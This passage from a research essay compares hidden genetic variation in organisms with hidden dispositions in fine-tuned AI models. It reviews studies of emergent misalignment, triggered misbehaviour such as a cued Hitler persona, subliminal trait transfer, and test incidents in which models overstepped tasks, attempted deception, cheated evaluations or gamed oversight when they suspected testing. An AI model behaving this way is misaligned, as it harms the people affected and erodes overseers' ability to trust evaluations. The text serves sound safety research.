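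The cavefish case is closer to the hypothesis than the fly case because it has hidden variants, a plausible natural trigger and a trait that evolution favoured. The evidence is still indirect, because Rohner and colleagues showed that surface fish carry variants for small eyes. The ancestors of cavefish could have lost their eyes through selection on such variants, but the finding does not prove that they did.

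The same disturbance can also affect different carriers in different ways. Yeyati, Bancewicz and colleagues (2007), in *Hsp90 Selectively Modulates Phenotype in Vertebrate Development*, gave zebrafish doses of an Hsp90 inhibitor too low to affect ordinary strains. The treatment worsened the eye defect of one mutant and eased that of another. In a third strain, it revealed severe eye malformations not seen in that strain before. When the researchers inbred the offspring of carriers that looked normal, malformations became more frequent. The share of individuals that change under a disturbance can therefore understate the share that carry the variants, so it would be a poor estimate of the variants' starting frequency.

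### Hidden variation and the speed of adaptation

The animal experiments show that hidden variation can become visible and respond to selection. Hayden and colleagues (2011) measured how much faster populations adapt when they contain hidden variation, using RNA enzymes, which are RNA molecules that speed up a chemical reaction. In a new chemical environment, populations with a great deal of hidden variation adapted six times faster than populations with little, according to *Using genomics to characterize evolutionary potential for conservation of wild populations* (Harrisson, Pavlova and colleagues, 2014).

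The reason differs from the hoarder's case. Duveau and Félix (2012), in *Role of Pleiotropy in the Evolution of a Cryptic Developmental Variation*, point out that no single hidden mutation in the RNA experiment had a strong effect. Rare combinations of several mutations helped, and these were more common in the population that had accumulated hidden variation. So a population may adapt quickly even if no member has the favoured trait at the start, as long as some are only a step or two away from it. An audit that checked only for agents that already hoard would miss agents that are close to hoarding.

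The factor of six applies to one type of molecule and one change of chemistry. It compares two amounts of hidden variation and cannot be used to estimate how many rounds a population of agents would need.

### Pesticide resistance, and how to tell old variants from new

By spraying pesticides, farmers have unintentionally run a much larger experiment. A variant that protects a weed from a herbicide is useless, or slightly harmful, until someone sprays. Hawkins and colleagues reviewed how resistance began in dozens of pests and found that some variants existed before the first spraying, while others arose by mutation afterwards.

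The most direct evidence that resistance can predate a pesticide comes from specimens collected before the pesticide was widely used. Some Australian sheep blowflies in museum collections, caught before organophosphate insecticides were introduced, carry mutations that protect against one of these insecticides, malathion. Another mutation in the same gene, which protects against the related insecticide diazinon, has been found only in later flies. A specimen of blackgrass, a common weed, dried in 1881, has a mutation that gives resistance to herbicides introduced almost a century later. Morning glories grown from seed stored in the 1980s, before the weedkiller glyphosate was widely used, already differed in their resistance to it.

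Finding a variant in a sample taken before selection began shows that it already existed, but a small sample can miss a rare variant. In 31 ryegrass populations never exposed to the herbicides being tested, an average of 0.4 percent of plants survived the dose that farmers use. At that rate, a sample of 100 plants would contain no resistant ones about two times in three.

Without old samples, geneticists estimate the variant's age from the DNA around it. A new mutation arises in one individual, and if it spreads fast, the neighbouring DNA spreads with it, so resistant individuals share a long identical stretch. Sexual reproduction reshuffles DNA in every generation, so an older variant has had time to end up beside many different sequences. A survey of 673 fruit fly lines from 34 populations found only a narrow shared stretch around a variant that gives resistance to the insecticide DDT,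 which suggests that the variant is older than DDT. The method has known weaknesses. Several independent new mutations can look like one old variant, and a population crash can also erase diversity.

The order in which mutations accumulated gives another clue. In a fungus that attacks wheat, one recent mutation reduces the effect of a new fungicide. Laboratory tests show that the mutation would be useful alone, but in the field it occurs only together with older resistance mutations, so it must have arisen after those had spread.

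Saved copies of AI agents correspond to the pinned flies, and a family tree of variants could show the order of changes. The neighbouring-DNA method would not work if owners copy agents whole, because nothing reshuffles their features. Hawkins and colleagues note that it fails for the same reason in organisms that reproduce by cloning.

The source of resistance differs by type of pest. Weeds have mostly evolved resistance from variants they already had, fungi mostly from new mutations, and insects from both. A trait that spreads under strong selection may therefore not have been present when selection began. Its early appearance suggests that it was, but the speed of the change alone does not prove it. The diamondback moth became resistant to a new class of insecticides within two years, probably from existing variants, because the species has great genetic diversity.

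Spraying is also far harsher than the selection considered so far. Suppose a herbicide kills 95 percent of ordinary plants and none of the resistant ones. If 0.4 percent of plants are resistant at first, their offspring always inherit the resistance, and no seed survives in the soil from earlier years, the resistant share rises to 7 percent after one season and 62 percent after two. With a 10 percent advantage per round, the same share would take 58 rounds to reach half. The closest equivalent on the exchange would be a shortage so severe that firms scrapped nearly every agent without a stock of computing time.

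### Novel environments often release nothing

If unfamiliar conditions generally released hidden variation, organisms would show more inherited differences in a foreign environment than at home. Johansson, Watts and colleagues (2021) tested this with a European damselfly in *Natural selection mediated by seasonal time constraints*. They collected eggs in northern Sweden, central Sweden and Poland, and raised 1,156 larvae in climate chambers. They kept some of the larvae from northern Sweden and Poland at the day lengths and temperatures of their home region, and others at those of the other region, which their ancestors had not experienced for thousands of generations.

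Inherited variation in body size, mass, wing length and development time did not generally increase under the foreign day lengths. Variation in development time tended to increase in southern larvae, but not in northern larvae. Johansson and colleagues say that a study of this size would detect only pronounced differences in some of its comparisons. They also suggest that selection may still be acting on the genes involved, or may have done so recently, which would have left little hidden variation to release.

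Their result agrees with two broader surveys that they summarise. A meta-analysis by Wood and Brodie pooled estimates of G, the table in Lande and Arnold's formula, and found that the novelty of an environment made no significant difference to it. Another, by Noble and colleagues, found no overall difference between familiar and novel environments in the total amount of inherited variation. Wood and Brodie thought that the lack of an objective measure of novelty might explain their result. An average near zero could also arise if some environments release variation and others suppress it. The surveys do, however, rule out treating the Hsp90 experiments as typical of what happens when conditions change.

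Past selection may explain part of the difference between cases. Donnelly, Cavers and colleagues (2018) grew 432 saplings from nine Scottish populations and flooded half of them for about a year (*Cryptic genetic variation and adaptation to waterlogging in Caledonian Scots pine*). The efficiency of photosynthesis varied more among the flooded saplings than among the others. The increase was smaller in trees from the wet west, whose ancestors had often stood in waterlogged soil, than in trees from the dry east. They infer that flooding had already removed the poorly adapted variants in the west. But they measured total variation among saplings, some of which may not be heritable.

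On this view, conditions that developers have tested, or that agents have met in use, should release little hidden variation. A shortage of computing time that no agent has faced could release more. Novelty would depend on what a lineage has gone through, which may differ from how strange the conditions look to an observer.

An organism can also carry plenty of hidden variation that affects no visible trait. Paaby and Gibson (2016), in *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics*, cite a worm study that located genetic differences affecting how active other genes are. Of the 308 differences that acted on distant genes, 59 percent did so only at certain temperatures, compared with 8 percent of the 188 that acted on nearby genes. Development prevents much of this variation from changing the body.

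Day length did affect how two of the damselflies' traits were related. Larvae from families that took longer to develop also grew larger under northern day lengths, whatever region they came from, but development time and size were unrelated under southern day lengths. If market conditions can likewise create or remove the covariance between fast bidding and hoarding, a correlated response predicted from measurements made before a shortage may not occur during it.

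### When conditions change slowly

The examples so far involve a sudden change. In *Slower environmental change hinders adaptation from standing genetic variation*, Guzella, Dey and colleagues (2018) compared a sudden change with a gradual one, using the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Their worms could reproduce only by fertilising themselves, so each lineage passed on its genes nearly intact, which makes them a closer match for copied agents than flies or fish are.

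All the populations descended from one ancestral population with at least 212 lineages. The researchers moved four of them straight into very salty conditions. For seven others, they raised the salt a little each generation until it reached the same level after 35 generations. After the sudden change, a lineage labelled L28 rose from near zero to nearly the whole population by generation 50. Under the gradual change, another lineage, L11, spread first, and L28 began to replace it only after the salt had reached its maximum.

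This happened because L11 reproduced faster than L28 at low and moderate salt, and L28 overtook it only at about three quarters of the final concentration. In the gradual treatment, selection therefore worked against L28 for roughly the first 25 generations, making it so rare that it could disappear by chance.

To see whether this had happened, Guzella and colleagues thawed frozen samples of the seven gradual populations from generation 35 and kept their descendants in high salt for another 30 generations, in populations of 10,000 and of 2,000 worms. L28 took off in every population founded from one sample and in none founded from three others. For the remaining three samples, it took off at only one of the two population sizes. Freezing and thawing may have caused some of the losses.

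If computing time on the exchange became scarce over two years instead of one month, agents that keep a modest reserve might do best at first and replace most of the others, including the one extreme hoarder. By the time a large stock became useful, there might be no hoarders left. A market that changes gradually could therefore lose a rare disposition that a sudden shock would have spread.

The result depends on no new variants arising. Guzella and colleagues note that slower change tends to help microbes adapt, because they rely mostly on new mutations and have more time for useful ones to arise. Developers produce new fine-tunes and scaffolds all the time, so a slow tightening of supply could also give them time to build an agent that hoards more effectively.

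### Hidden effects that spread for another reason

A variant can also become common while its effect is still hidden, if it has a second effect that is already useful. Duveau and Félix found such a variant in the *nath-10* gene of the worm *C. elegans*. They compared the standard laboratory strain, N2, with a wild strain. Both develop a normal vulva, the organ through which the worm lays eggs. But if a mutation elsewhere in the genome weakens the signals that guide the organ's development, N2 worms develop worse defects than the wild worms. The *nath-10* variant explains about half of that difference.

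The variant almost certainly arose in the laboratory between the late 1950s and about 1968, because all wild strains have the older version except two that are probably contaminated with N2. It also affects ordinary worms, which make about 10 percent more sperm when they carry it. Because sperm limits how many offspring a self-fertilising worm can have, these worms produce larger broods, though they mature slightly later.

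Duveau and Félix let the two versions compete on culture plates. Worms with the older version fell from 50 percent to 4.5 percent of the population in about 12 generations, or six weeks, which implies an advantage of 26 percent per generation for N2. In later trials with worms that differed from N2 in less of their DNA, the advantage was about 10 percent, plus or minus 8 points. Another gene may have contributed to the larger figure. Duveau and Félix think the variant probably helped N2 adapt to the laboratory, but say that nobody can now prove it.

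In *nath-10*, a single change causes both effects, so selective copying cannot separate them. If one change in training made agents both bid fast and hoard, an owner who copied only the bidding component would also copy the hoarding. Customers who pay for speed could then spread the tendency to hoard for years without noticing it.

Every N2 worm now carries the variant, so a disturbance that weakens vulval development exposes its effect in all of them at once. If selection had already spread a hidden disposition through a population of AI agents in the same way, its unmasking would look as if the agents had all inherited it from a common base model. An observer could distinguish the two histories only by checking older saved copies.

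### What carries over to AI agents

The same logic of selection applies to AI agents, because Lewontin's conditions do not depend on DNA. Among agents too, earlier selection can use up hidden variants, and the order in which environmental conditions arise can determine which variants remain.

The measured rates do not apply to AI agents. The advantages of 10 and 26 percent come from worms on a culture plate, and the 0.4 percent figure from ryegrass exposed to certain herbicides.

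It is even harder to infer from biology how often hidden variation would emerge in AI agents. Hsp90 became famous because disturbing it had dramatic effects, but the surveys of novel environments found no such effect on average. Even those surveys cover species that selection has shaped over thousands of generations or more. A fine-tuned model may be only a few weeks old, and selection may not yet have removed its hidden faults. On the other hand, derivatives of one base model may have had too little time to diverge at all.

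## Experiments on language models: how much hidden variation there is

Researchers can look for hidden dispositions in language models directly by fine-tuning copies of one model on different data and questioning each copy under many prompts. These experiments show how a hidden disposition can arise and when descendants inherit it. They reveal much less about how common it is before selection begins, because the researchers themselves create the models that have it.

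### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a narrow flaw in training data can change a model's behaviour broadly. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the assistant always wrote insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means AI behaviour that conflicts with what developers or users intend.

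Two control datasets helped to locate the cause. One paired the same coding requests with secure code. The other had the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that neither dataset made models broadly misaligned in the original tests. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause broad misalignment, and it seemed to matter that the assistant slipped it in without being asked.

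The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions the models are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original rate of 20 percent misaligned answers came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked after seeing that they brought out interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

### Misbehaviour that appears only on cue

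Ordinary testing would catch a model that gives misaligned answers in 6 percent of conversations. The hypothesis requires a model that passes the tests and misbehaves later, and Dubiński and colleagues produced several. They trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, as might happen when a few bad examples get into a large dataset. They then asked the usual test questions with and without a cue resembling the training data, such as an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

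| Model and training | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Python format | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | Python format | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Python format | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | Python format | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Mention of a class | Near zero | 7.1% |

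The last row revises the original finding about the teaching dataset, at least for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect.

In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was ordinary recipes without fish. The resulting version of GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

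These models are the closest analogue to hidden variation in biology. A trivial feature of the prompt that no tester thought to include can expose it.

A cue can also be a deliberate trigger. In a separate experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 90 examples that matched Adolf Hitler's biography and 3,000 harmless ones. Only the 90 included a particular formatting instruction. The model behaved normally until a prompt included that instruction, then answered as Hitler and became broadly misaligned.

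Dubiński and colleagues repeated this training with an inoculation prompt, an added instruction that makes the unwanted behaviour look expected, so that the model is less likely to adopt it generally. They trained ten models on identical data, varying only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. With the formatting instruction but no other prompt, four of the ten never claimed to be Hitler, three did so in at most 1 percent of answers, and in one the inoculation failed. Adding the harmless instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" revealed larger hidden differences among the other nine. Some still never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so in up to 90 percent of answers.

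Testers who know the training context can search for cues more efficiently. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares a model's internal activity just before it answers with its activity in the inoculation context. The more similar the two were, the more strongly a prompt brought back the suppressed behaviour, and this similarity predicted the effect better than similarity between the texts did. But someone who downloads a fine-tuned model often does not know what its maker trained it on.

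### How often fine-tuning has this effect

Emergent misalignment is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open-weight models, training each with two random seeds. They counted a model as affected if training on insecure code made it significantly more misaligned than training on secure code. Only two of the 12 were affected with both seeds, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Another three were affected with only one seed.

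Insecure code may be unusually weak at producing misalignment in smaller models. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which insecure code had no effect on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, but medical data made about 42 percent of its answers misaligned. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent for models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. The choice of fine-tuning data can therefore matter as much as the choice of base model.

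The length of training matters too. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and found that misalignment appeared late, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment entirely while keeping at least 90 percent of the coding skill. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also finds that the effect is highly sensitive to seemingly minor features of the training data. The number of carriers in a real population would then depend partly on how long fine-tuners train their models and how they format their data.

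One explanation, which *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues for, is that narrow training brings out a persona the model already has. A model learns to imitate many kinds of speakers from its original training text, and training it on examples of covert harm may make it more likely to imitate the malicious ones. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) supports this indirectly with its finding that a model's internal activity on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

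If this explanation is right, every derivative of a base model has the persona, and derivatives differ in how easily it comes out. They would resemble the RNA enzymes that lacked a useful trait but were only a step or two away from it. New carriers would then arise easily, which makes the hypothesis more plausible. But a shared influence, such as a popular dataset, could also turn many derivatives into carriers at once, making the disposition common without selection.

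These results don't give a starting frequency, because none of the studies measured how many fine-tuners use data of this kind. If one fine-tune in 100 included enough bad examples, and one in six of those acquired a hidden disposition, the starting frequency would be 1 in 600. At s = 0.1, carriers would then need 67 rounds to reach half the population, compared with 97 from a start of 1 in 10,000.

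### Whether descendants inherit it

A copy of a fine-tune has the same parameters as the original, so it has the same disposition if it runs in the same scaffold. The copy is less certain to keep that disposition if someone trains it further. In the experiment with 10,000 helpful conversations, the model gave misaligned answers in only 0.41 percent of cases after further training, even with the cue. The disposition survived, but at that rate it would have earned the agents carrying it very little.

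A disposition can also pass to a model that is not a copy. Developers often train a student model on a teacher model's output, a method called distillation. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a student can pick up the teacher's traits even when they are unrelated to the content of that output, and called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers, fine-tune the student on the rest, and ask the student for its favourite animal. In some cases, the student names cats much more often than it did before fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein note that Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misalignment through distillation.

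Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the student and teacher starting from the same parameters. Training the student to imitate the teacher on any task then tends to move all its parameters towards the teacher's, including those behind the unrelated trait. They failed to transmit traits between independently trained models, which suggested that a shared base model was necessary.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested that claim on small models whose makers had varied the starting parameters and the order of the training data separately. When teacher and student were the same model, the student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student in 97 percent of runs, by a median of 35.3 percentage points in those runs. When starting parameters and data order both differed, it did so in 19 percent of runs, by a median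 of 0.8 points. Because 19 percent is still more than chance would produce, the result suggests that a shared base helps a great deal but isn't required.

Part of the signal was simply how often each number occurred. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that kept only these frequencies. Students trained on the replacements still acquired 40 to 92 percent of the preference in one family of models, but 5 to 36 percent in another, so frequencies cannot be the whole explanation.

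*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains why traits transfer weakly between models. A trait corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity, and parts of that direction are specific to the model. Training a closely related student to imitate the teacher's numbers pushes it in the same direction, but a different model may have no matching direction.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect too fragile to be a dependable channel. It disappeared when they trained all of a student's parameters instead of a small add-on (LoRA), and they did not find it in Llama 3.1. Tang and colleagues did obtain transfer while training all parameters, using a 160-million-parameter model and a different training algorithm. The disagreement may be due to differences in the models and settings.

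This fragility also means that the inherited trait can itself be hidden. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a student of a teacher that favored wolves named wolves in 50 percent of its answers when the test began with the same standard instructions as its training. Without those instructions, it named them in 13 percent of its answers, close to its original 9 percent.

Subliminal learning can also shift related traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured preferences for 30 colours and found that transmitting one preference also shifts similar ones, sometimes more than the intended one. This resembles a correlated response, but it is caused by training rather than selection.

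These findings imply that, on the exchange, a hoarding disposition stored in a fine-tuned model's weights would pass reliably to exact copies and less reliably to models that learn from the model's output. The disposition would often be lost when a firm retrains its agent on a different base model. However, the experiments on subliminal learning mostly concern harmless preferences, such as a fondness for wolves, in fairly small models, and hoarding might transfer better or worse.

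### Differences between models in the same test

The experiments described so far gave models their dispositions on purpose, but researchers also test commercial models for dispositions that nobody intended. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs, including attempts at deception. AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

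Mythos 5 therefore overstepped its task in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 percent). The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. If the runs were independent, a gap this wide between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would be unlikely to arise by chance.

But the runs were not independent. One agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left online. Some prompts also contained an error that made the task look impossible by permitted means. OpenAI notes in its account of the tests that AISI had deliberately opened internet access, switched off some safeguards, and not told the agents how they could use the internet. The incident shows that some advanced models can act this way under permissive conditions, but 21 and 3 percent are poor estimates of how often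 they would do so elsewhere.

The reuse of leftover material also shows a kind of inheritance outside the model. What an earlier agent left behind changed a later agent's behaviour, although nobody had altered or copied any weights.

In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in a simulated test more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite ranking. In simulated browsing and office work, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned actions such as unauthorised transactions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes another OpenAI result, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did.

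Which model misbehaves more can depend on the conditions, just as the two worm lineages swapped ranks as the salt concentration rose. A model that looks safer in one test may therefore have the disposition that a different market would reward.

Some undesirable dispositions are already common. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested in its cybersecurity evaluations sometimes tried to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6 percent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. If every base model has some tendency to cheat, selection isn't needed to make that tendency common. Its only effect could be to favour variants that cheat more often.

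### One percent of runs and one percent of variants

Rates like these don't establish the starting frequency of a disposition in a population. Suppose that hoarding occurs in 1 percent of cases on the exchange. All 10,000 agents could be identical, each with a 1 percent chance of hoarding in any round. Or 100 agents could hoard in every round while the other 9,900 never do. The recorded amount of hoarding would be the same in both populations, but selection could change only the second.

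In the identical population, an owner who copies this month's top earner may well copy an agent that happened to hoard. The copy has the same 1 percent chance of hoarding as every other agent, so hoarding stays at 1 percent. In the mixed population, a hoarder's copy is also a hoarder, and the share of hoarders grows according to the odds rule.

Price's equation covers both populations and the cases in between. Let r be the share of rounds in which a variant hoards, and suppose that hoarding in a round adds s copies on average. The variant then leaves 1 + sr copies per round, and if copies keep their parent's r, then

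change in average r = s × Var(r) / (1 + s × r̄)

where r̄ is the average of r over all agents and Var(r) is its variance between variants. Luck within a variant does not appear in the formula. With identical agents, Var(r) is zero and nothing changes. With 1 percent constant hoarders, Var(r) is 0.0099, so at s = 0.1 hoarding rises by about 0.1 percentage points in the first round.

Real variants would probably differ in degree. If half of them hoard in 0.5 percent of rounds and the other half in 1.5 percent, the average is still 1 percent, but Var(r) is only 0.000025. Hoarding then rises about 400 times more slowly than in the mixed population. It also cannot exceed 1.5 percent until someone creates a variant that hoards more.

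AISI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of runs comes from a single model. The figure reflects chance and differences between tasks, and it doesn't show how fine-tunes of that model would differ. The ten models trained with the inoculation prompt are better evidence for the hypothesis, because they differed consistently under the same prompt. Comparing Mythos 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol also measures differences between variants, but those variants are whole models, and there are few of them to choose from.

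If owners copy an agent's memory along with the model, the effects of one lucky run can be inherited too. A test of the model without its memory would miss this variation.

### When models suspect a test

The invented hoarder buys too much whenever no one checks its holdings, so the most worrying cue for testers is any sign that it is being tested. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, a document on the model's tested capabilities and risks, OpenAI (2026) uses "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how someone is grading, rewarding or monitoring it. If the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean, OpenAI calls it oversight gaming. A model would be doing this if it behaved well only because it expected to be graded.

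OpenAI counts metagaming by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, so it misses any model that reacts to the signs of a test without mentioning them. OpenAI says that auditors need techniques that go beyond reading this reasoning.

An agent that suspects it is being tested could also behave worse. AISI could not establish when the agent in its July incident understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. An agent that thinks a scenario is fictional might take actions it would avoid in deployment. The rate of 9 runs out of 43 could therefore overstate real-world risk, just as a test that finds no bad behaviour could understate it.

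A model can pass a test and misbehave afterwards without responding to signs that it is being tested. The model trained on fish recipes gave different answers because the subject changed, and there is no reason to think it was avoiding detection. Testers could tell these two explanations apart by keeping the task and its wording almost constant and varying only the signs of supervision. If behaviour changes with those signs, adding more subjects to the ordinary test will not reveal the change.

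### What a survey of fine-tunes would have to measure

None of these experiments sampled the fine-tunes that people publish or use, so a starting frequency of 1 in 10,000 remains an assumption. To measure the frequency, researchers could give every variant the same test and count those that carry the disposition, much as others did when they tested ryegrass with herbicide.

A survey of hidden dispositions would need a random sample of model variants. It should record each variant's base model and how many agents run on that variant, because a hidden disposition in a fine-tune that nobody uses adds nothing to the starting frequency. If 1 variant in 10,000 has the disposition, the sample would need about 30,000 variants for a 95 percent chance of including at least one that has it.

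The number of questions needed per variant depends on whether the surveyors know the cue. One version of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time with the Python format. Twelve answers with that cue would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one misaligned answer. Without the cue, the rate was below 0.4 percent, so the same chance would require at least about 750 answers. At twelve answers each, 30,000 variants would require 360,000 answers, fewer than the million that Schreiber and Goldstein evaluated for their paper. However, loading so many models would be expensive, and the surveyors would have to try many cues because they would not know the right one.

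At such low frequencies, most flagged variants would be false positives. If the test wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary variants, it would flag about 300 of them along with three carriers. The surveyors would have to retest each flagged variant many times to see whether the behaviour was a stable tendency or chance. They would also have to compare each variant with its base model, because the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned is partly arbitrary. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that absolute rates changed with the cut-off, but the difference between models before and after fine-tuning kept the same pattern.

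A survey designed for the hypothesis would also test the descendants of models that carry hidden dispositions, by retraining the carriers on harmless data, distilling them, and moving their scaffolds to other base models. It would have to observe agents handling money or resources, because a model that gives alarming answers to a bored traveller may trade normally. Whether such dispositions earn anything is a separate question.

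*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) has some of these features. It fine-tunes eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets, and for twelve of the datasets it includes a harmless version with the same prompts, to separate the effect of the bad answers from that of fine-tuning in general. But it uses only datasets selected because they induce misalignment, and it trains each model on each dataset only once. The resulting 104 fine-tunes can show which data produce which kind of misbehaviour, but not how common each kind is among the models that people download.

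## Records of copying and use: which model variants spread

Researchers have records of which model variants exist, what they descend from and how often people download them. Most of these records come from Hugging Face, where developers publish open-weight models. Nobody has checked the fine-tunes that people download for hidden dispositions, and the records can't show whether any hoarders exist, but they show how copying works in a real population. That copying differs in several ways from what the odds rule assumes.

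### Family trees

A developer who uploads a fine-tune to Hugging Face can add a tag that names its parent. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these tags to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models then on the platform. One tree begins with an IBM language model and has 147 members over five generations. The IBM model had 18 direct offspring. Five were fine-tunes, and the rest were quantised versions, which store the parameters at lower precision so the model runs on cheaper hardware. Only two of the 18 had offspring.

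*Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the platform held 2,556,240 models by February 2026 and identifies a parent for 750,495 of them, or 29 percent. The others include true base models, but probably also many derivatives whose makers didn't tag a parent. Some kinds of descent never get a tag, such as Qwen3's from Qwen2. Recorded family trees therefore understate shared ancestry, so assuming that carriers are independent is even less safe than the tags suggest.

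Most derivatives have no recorded offspring. After cleaning their data, Wei and colleagues had a network of 685,139 models, more than 600,000 of them derivatives. Of these derivatives, 29,286 (fewer than 5 percent) had offspring. One connected group of families contained 44 percent of the network.

Wei and colleagues also measured whether a new derivative draws developers away from its parent. For each derivative with offspring, they counted the models released in the following 90 days that were built on the derivative alone (X), on its parent alone (Z) and on both (Y). They calculated (X − Z)/(X + Y + Z), which is 1 if everyone switched to the derivative and −1 if everyone stayed with the parent. The average was −0.53, and the most common value was close to −1. Positive values were typical only among derivatives with about 150 or more offspring.

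A disposition in an ordinary fine-tune is unlikely to spread by further fine-tuning, because hardly anyone builds on ordinary fine-tunes. A disposition could still become common if many people ran exact copies of the fine-tune that has it, or if it arose in one of the few models that thousands of others descend from.

### How offspring differ from their parents

Laufer and colleagues compared models by the descriptions published with them, such as licence, language and task. Members of a family resembled each other more than random pairs did, but two fine-tunes of the same model usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. This means that fine-tunes tend to depart from the parent in the same direction. If the changes were random, each fine-tune would usually resemble the parent more than it resembled the other fine-tune.

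The licence changed in 15 percent of 320,065 recorded inheritances. Of these changes, 84 percent fit a single ordering of licences that runs roughly from restrictive to permissive. Some of the changes may breach the parent's licence. The stated task changed in 23 percent of cases. Lists of supported languages became shorter and drifted towards English. A derivative's documentation was about half as long as its parent's, and in about 30 percent of cases it contained a phrase indicating that software had generated it. This software may account for part of the resemblance between siblings, since it fills in similar text for everyone who uses it.

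Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressures explain some of these trends. But a change between parent and offspring belongs to the transmission term in Price's equation. Permissive licences become more common because developers change the licence when they upload a derivative, which would happen even if every model had the same number of offspring. Detecting selection would require comparing the number of offspring of models with different licences.

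Testers also can't learn much about a model's behaviour from its description, because two fine-tunes with identical tags could differ in whether they hoard. Shrinking documentation is a more direct problem, because it leaves testers with fewer hints about which cues to try. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79 percent of downloads in 2022 to about 39 percent in 2025.

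The nearest thing to a measured inheritance rate comes from *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026), which tracked an ability, handling images together with text. The ability appeared in 50 of 22,928 fine-tunes of text-only models (0.2 percent) and in 1,005 of 1,526 fine-tunes of models that already had it (66 percent). Fine-tunes of text-only models gained it so rarely that 94.5 percent of all fine-tunes with the ability had a parent with it. Three parents produced 49 percent of the fine-tunes that inherited it.

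If no new carriers arose, a rare trait lost in about a third of copies would gain share only if its carriers left at least 52 percent more offspring than other models, since 1.52 × 0.66 is about 1. The true loss may be smaller, because Cebrian relied on task labels that uploaders choose, and some uploaders may have changed only the label. Unlike image processing, a disposition needs no extra components, so it could be both easier to acquire and easier to lose.

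### What the records can stand for

Applying the population models to these data means choosing a record to stand for each biological quantity, and every choice has a weakness.

| Record | What it can stand for | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Number of derivatives | Offspring | Each derivative is a new, altered variant. An exact copy that someone runs privately leaves no entry. |
| Downloads | Use | One download may serve a million conversations or none. |
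| Tokens served (the amount of text a model processes for customers) | Use | Published figures cover only some models and some customers. |
| Time between releases | Length of a generation | Old models stay in use after new ones appear, and owners can copy an agent many times between releases. |

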